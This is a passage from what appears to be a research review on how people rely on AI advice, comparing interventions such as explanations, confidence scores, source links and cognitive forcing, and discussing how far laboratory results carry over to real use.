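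Two findings differ from those of 2024. People improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, and dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results against both standards. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory. An AI that gives explanations may also be a better AI, and they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

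As AI systems outperform people at more tasks, more decisions will resemble the fake hotel review task than the bird task. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows what happens over 1,000 cases.

| AI's accuracy | Cases where they disagree | Disagreements where she is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 420 | 210 |
| 90% | 340 | 70 |
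| 97% | 312 | 21 |

With the most accurate AI, she can improve on its answers only by finding the 21 cases out of 312 that it gets wrong. If she overruled it on 50 cases at random, she would correct about 3 errors and introduce about 47, so she would get more cases right by accepting every answer.

There can still be good reasons to involve her. The 21 errors might include a fatal dose, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including if they catch rare but very serious mistakes. She may also be better than the AI at one part of the task, such as asking a patient the right questions. Either way, she needs help finding the few cases where her judgment adds something, and she can't identify them from a general warning that the AI can be wrong.

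### How do the interventions compare?

The next table combines the main results from the earlier sections and the meta-analyses. A dash means those results don't show a clear effect either way or don't cover that outcome.

Reported trust has its own column because it can change without a matching change in behaviour. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and concluded that people who say they trust an AI less don't consistently rely on it less. Only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors, and participants' reliance fell less than their trust ratings.

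| Intervention | Reported trust | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Slightly higher when the score is high | – | – | No consistent gain | Moderate that people follow the scores, weak on accuracy |
| First-person hedges | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher | Higher with an AI that was wrong half the time | Weak: one main experiment, with 404 people |
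| Shading of doubtful words | – | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | No significant change | Weak: one experiment, with 192 people |
| Explanations | Higher | Often higher, but lower if errors are easy to see | Often lower | Higher by 0.09 standard deviations | Strongest on accuracy: 33 studies |
| Source links | Higher, even if the citations are false | Lower | Lower | Higher | Weak on reliance: one experiment, with 308 people |
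| Human-like appearance or warm tone | Usually higher | Higher with a warm tone | – | – | Moderate on trust, weak on reliance |
| Cognitive forcing | Little change | Usually lower, but higher in one test of answering first | Probably higher | No clear change | Moderate: several experiments, which partly conflict |
| Second opinions | – | – | – | – | Weak: two studies with a positive influence on appropriate reliance |
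| Training about limits | Small and inconsistent effects | – | – | – | Weak: few studies, one of them with 418 people |
| Adaptive prompts | – | Lower with a written message | – | No significant change | Weak: 116 people, and the prompts were always right |
| Outcome feedback with explanations | – | – | – | Possibly higher | Weak: 24 effect sizes and no direct test |

Underreliance is the emptiest column, so interventions that make people reject more advice may look better in the table than they are.

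Source links are the only intervention in the table that reduced both kinds of error, though only in an experiment where every link was real and relevant.

The rows are also hard to compare because the AI was more accurate in some experiments than in others. For four interventions, the published figures are enough to estimate what would happen with a more accurate AI. The estimates below show the change in correct answers out of 100, compared with the same AI without the intervention. The row for cognitive forcing uses the choice of ingredient in the meal experiment.

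| Intervention | AI right on 50 of 100 | AI right on 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | +8 | +7 |
| Explanations from a chatbot | +3 | +9 |
| Cognitive forcing | +7 | −3 |
| First-person hedges placed at random | +3 | −2 |

Cognitive forcing and random hedges made people less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, so they help when the AI is often wrong but do harm when it is usually right. Explanations have the opposite effect because they made people more likely to follow any advice. When the AI is 90% accurate, explanations give the best results, even though people would follow more of its wrong answers than they would without explanations.

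These numbers are rough, because people would probably respond differently to an AI they had seen succeed 90% of the time. The numbers also don't reflect that some errors are worse than others.

So the best choice depends on the system. For a chatbot that answers factual questions, links to real sources have the most promising results, though these come from a single experiment. Cognitive forcing is a reasonable choice where the AI is often wrong and a careful person could see its mistakes. Explanations have been studied more extensively than either, and the evidence shows that they have a very small benefit.

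### How far do the results carry over to real use?

Most participants were not experts. In Mehrotra and colleagues' review, 67.4% of the user studies recruited non-experts. All the driving studies recruited licensed drivers, but only three of the other experiments recruited people with expertise in the task. In Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online workers, and about half of the 22 acknowledged this as a limitation. In Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, 61 studies took place in laboratories, 40 online and none in the field.

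Experts might do better with the same interventions. A doctor who sees a low confidence score can use her own knowledge, whereas participants in the income experiment had little relevant knowledge. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online workers gained less from AI than other participants, although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

But experts may also make a different mistake and rely on AI too little. One study in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey found that experts were less willing than lay people to rely on automation. Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians reading MRI scans often ignored advice that would have corrected them. Cognitive forcing would be the wrong remedy for people who already reject too much advice.

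Participants usually stood to lose only points or a small bonus. Marcoccia and colleagues paid for accuracy and found that people took more care when errors had consequences. Low stakes could therefore make overreliance look worse than it is at work. They could also make interventions look weaker, because people with little to lose have little reason to use a link or a confidence score.

Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Guznov and colleagues in which a higher workload led people to rely more on the system. An uncertainty display that takes effort to read might reduce overreliance in a quiet laboratory but increase it in a busy emergency department.

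Short experiments are a particular problem for research on accurate AI because participants see few errors. Someone who makes 30 decisions with an AI that is right 97% of the time would see about one error, and would need almost 700 decisions to see 20. Researchers avoid this by choosing hard questions or by simulating the AI, as 7 of Raees and Papangelis' 22 studies did, and they often make it wrong in a quarter or half of cases. Their participants see errors often enough to stay alert, but someone who uses an accurate system every day may go weeks without noticing one and could lose the habit of checking.

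Short experiments can also miss what people learn over time. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Rechkemmer and colleagues in which participants received false figures for a system's reliability but soon disregarded them and went by what they saw. Users might likewise learn to discount irrelevant badges, provided they find out when the system was wrong.

Some recent research uses more realistic participants and settings. Campagner and colleagues, for example, studied medical practitioners, but did not compare ways of presenting the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues cite field experiments with generative AI, including one by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) on knowledge workers' productivity and the quality of their work. Such experiments can show whether people work better with AI than without it, but not whether a confidence score or an explanation would help them notice when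 the AI is wrong.
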